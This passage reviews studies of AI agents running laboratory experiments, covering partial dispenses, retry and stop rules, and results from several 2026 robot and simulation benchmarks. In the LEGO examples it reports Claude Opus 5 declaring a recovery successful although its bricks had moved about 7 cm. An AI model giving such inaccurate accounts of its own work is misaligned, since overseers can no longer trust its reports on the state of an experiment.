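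In the second round, the researchers also tested the strands against other proteins. Of the 89 that appeared to bind myoglobin, 72 also stuck to other proteins. The share of binders specific to myoglobin had fallen from 75.0% to 19.1%. Using these tests, an agent traced the problem to one folded shape of DNA that was common in the designs and stuck to almost anything. The third round mostly avoided that shape, and the specific share rose back to 72.4%.

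The correction also had to suit the experiment. For myoglobin, the agent subtracted the expected binding to the magnetic beads that hold the protein. It found that the same calculation would have added false positives for thrombin, a second protein, and proposed a different test there. Leaving out the correction also caused errors. A classifier that the team trained on early data, before subtracting the binding to the beads, learned to favour the sticky shape, and its predictions in later rounds were in the wrong direction.

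## Recovery after a failed step, tested on robots and simulated benches

To recover from a failed step, an agent has to notice the problem, work out what happened, choose a next action that won't make things worse, and carry it out. Cameras and sensors mainly help with noticing, and in the tests with planted faults they missed many failures. Several 2026 studies examined the other parts of recovery, mostly in simulation, though two used real robot arms.

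### Repeating a partial transfer

If an agent repeats a dispensing step that has already delivered liquid to a well, the second dose adds to the first, and the plate has no protection against this. Database software often does. A program can usually repeat a read request that times out, but repeating a request that changes data is riskier, so programmers often attach an identifier that lets the server discard duplicates.

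In the twofold dye dilution, suppose column 5 holds 200 µL of dye and column 6 holds 100 µL of water. The robot draws up 100 µL from column 5, but a blockage stops the dispense after 60 µL, leaving 40 µL in the tip. If the dye in column 5 has a strength of 1, column 6 should have reached 100/200 = 0.5, but it reaches only 60/160 = 0.375.

| Next action | Strength in column 6 | Volume in column 6 | Volume left in column 5 |
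|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.375 | 160 µL | 100 µL |
| Repeat the full transfer with a new tip | 0.615 | 260 µL | 0 µL |
| Add 40 µL from column 5 with a new tip | 0.5 | 200 µL | 60 µL |
| Push out the 40 µL still in the tip | 0.5 | 200 µL | 100 µL |

Repeating the transfer makes column 6 about 23% too concentrated and empties column 5. Adding 40 µL corrects column 6 but leaves column 5 with 40% less liquid than planned. A plate reader that shines light down through the wells would then measure about 40% less absorbance in column 5, even though the dye concentration there is correct.

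Pushing out the rest of the liquid is the only action in the table that restores the original plan, and the robot can't do it after throwing the tip away. The webcam monitor AEGIS paused its live runs just as the robot dropped the used tip, which was too late for this repair.

The agent also needs to know how much liquid arrived. If a camera image shows only that between 50 and 70 µL did, adding 40 µL gives a strength between 0.474 and 0.524. This error of up to about 5% carries into every later column. A saved record of the deck, like the one VERID used to resume an interrupted run, helps only if somebody corrects it for the liquid that didn't arrive.

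### Faults, negative results and unclear readings

A monitor also has to avoid repairing experiments that worked. In the test of salt and dye colour, the agent should add the salt or prepare a new well if the salt never reached the well, but keep the negative result if the salt was there.

Treating every negative result as a suspected fault would bias the findings. Suppose salt has no effect on the measured outcome, but each comparison has a 5% chance of showing one by accident. An agent that repeats the experiment after each negative result, up to three runs, and stops at the first positive one will report an effect 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of the time. The agent should instead decide whether to repeat based on evidence about the execution, such as a missed dispense or a failed control, and not on whether it expected the result.

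A reading can also be too unclear to support either conclusion, for instance when a balance has not settled or a faint colour is within the instrument's noise. The agent should then measure again before it touches the sample. Adding more liquid first could ruin a good sample and destroy the evidence of what happened.

### Noticing and recovering in software

In October, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents that notice a fault are more likely to recover from it. The agents used software tools, not laboratory equipment, for tasks such as managing files, booking travel and trading. The six models were reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek (R1 and V3), all well behind the strongest models available by then.

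Each faulty run contained one planted fault, in which a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if its name had changed, or returned a plausible but wrong value. Only the wrong value came without an error message. Agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked properly, so some apparent detections may be false alarms that coincided with a fault.

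Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run by the same model. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were 51% higher when the agent noticed the fault. After adjusting for the model as well, they were 29% higher, or roughly six percentage points at a recovery rate of about 55%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.098). The unadjusted recovery rates, 55.6% when agents noticed the fault and 55.7% when they didn't, are misleading because wrong values were the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from.

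Noticing a fault was at best a weak predictor of recovery here, partly because the study defined recovery by the final state of the software environment. A wrong value changed what the agent read but left the environment intact, so an agent could believe the value, tell the user something false and still finish the task in the correct state. The measure is also noisy, since two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%.

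The reasoning models recovered at about the same rate as their non-reasoning counterparts. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Telling the two Claude models to check every result did not improve detection.

These faults were easier to recover from than many laboratory ones. Each occurred once, none left the environment partly changed, and recovery always remained possible. On a bench, a partial dispense changes the sample and a jammed motor may stay jammed. Noticing a fault probably matters more there, because an agent that carries on unaware can spoil every later well. Retrying would also be more dangerous, because repeated dispenses of slightly different volumes would all end up in the same well. Depending on the fault, the agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, usually with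 different arguments.

The difficulty with silent faults seems more likely to carry over to laboratories, since it concerns how models interpret the results they receive. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar weakness when tools returned truncated data.

### Choosing the next action

In a laboratory, the right next action often depends on what the last one achieved. The benchmark *Labference* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) uses a simulated robot arm to test whether agents account for this. It pairs situations that have the same goal and rule but differ in one physical detail that changes the correct action.

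One pair of tests involves a centrifuge with twelve slots, in which two tubes of equal mass must sit opposite each other. The second tube belongs in slot 7 if the first is in slot 1, but in slot 8 if the first was placed in slot 2 by mistake. A robot gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both tests, so one that always chooses slot 7 gets none. Other pairs compare a successful placement of the first tube with a failed one. When the placement fails, the robot has to deal with the first tube before touching the second.

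The benchmark scores a robot's choice of object separately from its execution. A robot that reaches for the right weight and drops it gets credit for the choice but fails on execution. This is useful for deciding what to fix, since better motor control won't help a robot that picks the wrong object.

The first results come from a simpler weighing task. An unknown sample sits on a balance, and the robot has to bring the total to a target by adding one weight of 10, 20, 50 or 100 g. If the target is 180 g, the robot should add the 50 g weight when the balance reads 130 g and the 20 g weight when it reads 160 g.

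The researchers tested two vision-language-action (VLA) policies, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5, which turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements. They trained each policy on 180 demonstrations of the task. They also tested a system driven by an unspecified GPT model.

| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 8 (16%) |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 9 (18%) | 4 (8%) |
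| GPT-driven system | 10 | 10 (100%) | 8 (80%) |

Picking one of the four weights at random would be right about 25% of the time, so there is no sign that either VLA policy used the balance reading. Their scores may also include trials in which the arm never picked up a weight. π0.5's main problem was choosing the weight rather than moving it. When it chose correctly, it completed the task in eight of ten trials, the same as the GPT-driven system.

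In one trial the balance read 170 g and the target was 180 g, but π0.5 added the 100 g weight. In a similar trial GR00T-N1.5 added the 50 g weight. Both policies transferred the weights successfully, so a monitor that checked only the grasp and release would have recorded a success.

The GPT-driven system's failures began when it gripped the weight poorly and let it slip. It then tried to pick the weight up again. *Labference* does not yet report how often these attempts succeeded, and the researchers have not yet run the paired tests, so the weighing results are better evidence about the choice of weight than about recovery. The systems were also tested under different conditions, because the VLA trials varied the layout, sample and target, while the GPT trials varied only the initial setup.

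Speed would be a serious problem outside the simulator. The GPT-driven system needed about 30 minutes of computation per trial to produce about 50 seconds of movement. The simulator pauses its physics while the model computes, but a real sample could dry out, cool or react in that time.

### Carrying out the action in simulation

In October, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested more complete experiments in *EmbodiedLab*, also entirely in simulation. The benchmark has 35 tasks, including measuring a spring's stiffness, finding a lens's focal length and titrating an acid. The agent gets a goal but no procedure. It controls a robot arm, reads the instruments through three cameras, and has to put the bench back in order at the end.

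Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 41.4% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 35.7%, and GPT-6.1 Sol 25.7%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 each succeeded 8.6% of the time, Qwen3.8-Max succeeded 2.9% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash never succeeded.

For each failed run, Gao and colleagues identified the earliest error that the agent did not correct and that made success impossible. This leaves out errors that agents did correct, so the results can't be used to calculate a recovery rate. Errors in handling the apparatus accounted for 62% to 80% of failed runs, depending on the agent. The weaker agents mostly let parts slip or tip over, or missed the keys they were trying to press. The three strongest agents more often hit something with the arm or put a part down in the wrong place. Observation errors, such as misreading a digit, accounted for 8% to 23% of failed runs.

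In about half of their failed runs, the strongest agents had collected enough good readings before they went wrong. In some of these runs they submitted a wrong result, and in others they had an accurate result but knocked over or misplaced a part while tidying up. Lack of time was seldom the cause. On the 30 tasks that asked for a specific measurement or setup, only 8.6% of failed runs used up the budget, so in most of them the agent submitted an answer or gave up when it could have tried again.

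To separate physical handling from planning and reading, the researchers changed five of the tasks for three agents. In one condition, software carried out every physical operation the agent requested. In another, the agent received a handout with the method and formulas.

| Condition | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged task | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Method supplied | 20% | 0% | 0% |
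| Operations carried out by software | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The effect of taking over the handling is so large that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On these five tasks, the agents generally knew what to do but could not do it with the arm. It's less clear that adding the handout made them worse. Every score for a single task is 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests two runs per task and ten per condition. The drop from 90% to 80% would then be a single run. Some of the agents with handouts did make careless errors, such as reading a pointer before the tray had stopped moving.

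Giving the agents exact depth measurements and software that planned collision-free movements helped much less, raising success by at most ten percentage points. The agents still had to grasp and place the objects themselves.

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), another October benchmark, includes an automated biology laboratory, also simulated, with some faults that are closer to the partial-dispense problem. An agent dilutes and measures liquids in plates while the simulator introduces missing supplies, blocked camera views, delays and actions that only partly work. When an action's effect is partial or uncertain, the agent is supposed to look again and update its account of the liquids before retrying.

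Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and three versions of GPT-5.6 scored between 59.0 and 85.2 out of 100. Each score is a weighted total, not a success rate. Having the right liquids in the right places counts for 30%, checking the state by camera for 20%, recovery from faults for 15%, and efficiency, safety and valid commands for the rest. In principle, an agent could get all the liquids wrong and still score 70. Dai and colleagues do not give the recovery scores separately.

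Scores also seemed to depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.2 with one harness and 68.0 with another. Some of that gap may be chance, since each combination had only 10 to 30 test cases, but the gap is still a reason not to attribute a laboratory score to the model alone.

The study's examples of recovery come from a different simulated task, building with LEGO. GPT-6 Astra retrieved a support brick that had fallen off the platform, adjusted the spacing and continued building. Claude Opus 5 retrieved a base brick that had turned upside down, but put it back still upside down and built on top of it. In another case, Claude Opus 5's supporting bricks had moved about 7 cm, but it declared the recovery successful and planned to place the next brick at the old location.

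Dai and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra recovered in four of ten cases and Claude Opus 5 in five of ten. But the three outcomes they list for each model should total ten, and they add up to six for GPT-6 Astra and eleven for Claude, so the examples are more useful than the rates.

Neither benchmark measured how much fresh observations help in its laboratory tasks by withholding them. In the LEGO tasks, the models missed misalignments of a few millimetres even with extra camera views, so another look may not help if the error is too small for the model to detect.

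### Retrying, restoring and stopping on real robots

The most explicit retry rules come from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent*. They used a real two-armed robot to pipette liquids, open and close tubes, and move plates in and out of an incubator. Their system checks the conditions for each step beforehand and the outcome afterwards. Its response to a problem depends on what it finds and on whether it is still learning the task or already being evaluated:

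| Situation after a failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the step still hold, the partial effects allow another attempt, and attempts remain | Retry |
| A condition no longer holds, but existing skills can restore it | Restore it, check, then resume |
| Recovery needs a skill the robot lacks | Learn it, with human teaching if needed; stop during evaluation |
| The state is still unclear after further observation | Ask a person during learning; stop during evaluation |
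| The experiment is no longer valid | Stop |

If a machine fails to tighten the cap on a tube, the robot can run the machine again, but it has to reposition the tube first if the tube has shifted. After a partial liquid transfer, the arm may be able to repeat the movement, but the rules forbid a retry if the liquid already delivered would make the result invalid.

Zhang and colleagues ran two procedures. Treating a plate and loading it into the incubator took 20 steps, and washing a plate took 31. They compared runs with and without recovery, then ran a separate set to distinguish retries from restoration.

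| Procedure and test | No recovery | Retries only | Retries and restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate treatment, main test | 27 of 50 | Not tested | 33 of 50 |
| Plate washing, main test | 20 of 50 | Not tested | 29 of 50 |
| Plate treatment, separate test | 20 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Plate washing, separate test | 14 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

Across all four comparisons, the full recovery system raised completed runs from 81 of 180 (45%) to 109 of 180 (61%), a difference that would rarely occur by chance. The separate contribution of restoration is less certain, because adding it to retries raised completed runs from 41 to 47 of 80, a difference that could easily occur by chance.

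Long procedures need very reliable steps. Without recovery, the robot's individual skills succeeded 96.9% of the time on average. If every step had that success rate and failures were independent, a 20-step run would succeed about 53% of the time and a 31-step run about 37%, close to the 54% and 40% in the main test. On the same assumptions, recovery prevented between a third and two-fifths of the failures that would have ended a run. To complete 90% of the 31-step runs, the robot would have to limit unrecovered failures to about one in 300 steps.

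In the separate test, 33 of the 80 runs with full recovery still failed. The main cause was poor alignment or contact in 16 runs and the state of the liquid in nine. Four runs completed every step and failed only the final checks, so the checks between steps miss some errors.

The system never called a person during these trials. It had asked for teaching 26 times while learning the first procedure and nine times while learning the second, when it could reuse many skills. Stopping an evaluation run is cautious, but it may waste a sample that someone in the room could have saved. The trials don't show whether the system would call for help at the right time in a working laboratory.

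*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on blocking bad actions beforehand. Its agent controlled a real robot arm that poured liquids and used a balance and a water-quality meter. Before each action, a safety gate checks that the command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible. For instance, the gate blocks a command to pick up the pH meter while the arm is holding a test tube. The agent then receives the reason for the block and makes a new plan. After each action, the agent measures the result and chooses the next action. The main paper sets out no separate rules for retrying a step or restoring a condition, and no point at which the agent calls a person.

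Recovery works best when a later action can correct an earlier one. If the agent pours too little water, it can add more, but it can't easily remove an excess, so the pouring skill begins to stop the flow before the balance reaches the target. After 40 practice trials, the system adapted the stopping point to different amounts of water, sugar solution and olive oil, and 41 of 43 test pours were within 0.2 g of the target.

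In another test, the agent had to bring a solution to pH 5. Wang and colleagues compared four methods, running each with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Act chose actions directly, and ReAct added reasoning during the task. The inner loop added state tracking and the full safety process, and LabEvolver also used lessons from earlier trials.

| Method | Reached pH 5 | Mean number of additions | Blocked actions, all models | Mean time |
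|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 of 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 11.2 min |
| ReAct | 3 of 3 | 5.7 | 5 | 25.8 min |
| Inner loop only | 3 of 3 | 4.7 | 18 | 25.0 min |
| LabEvolver | 3 of 3 | 2.3 | 2 | 13.4 min |

Each combination of model and method appears to have been run only once, so small differences mean little. The reported 60% reduction in blocked actions relative to ReAct is a drop from five to two. Qwen accounted for 15 of the 18 blocked actions with the inner loop. State tracking and the safety process barely changed the average time, but adding lessons from earlier trials nearly halved it.

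Wang and colleagues describe Act as one-shot generation and credit the other methods' success to their use of feedback. Their test is the closest these studies come to a physical comparison of methods with and without feedback. But Act also lacked the reasoning that ReAct had, so the test cannot show whether feedback or reasoning made the difference.

Correcting one property of a solution can disturb another. If the agent adds too much acid, it can add a base to bring the pH back, but the extra dissolved ions will generally raise the solution's electrical conductivity. When the agent had to reach target values for both pH and conductivity, lessons from similar experiments reduced the number of additions it needed from 21 to 11, and it finished in less than half the time.
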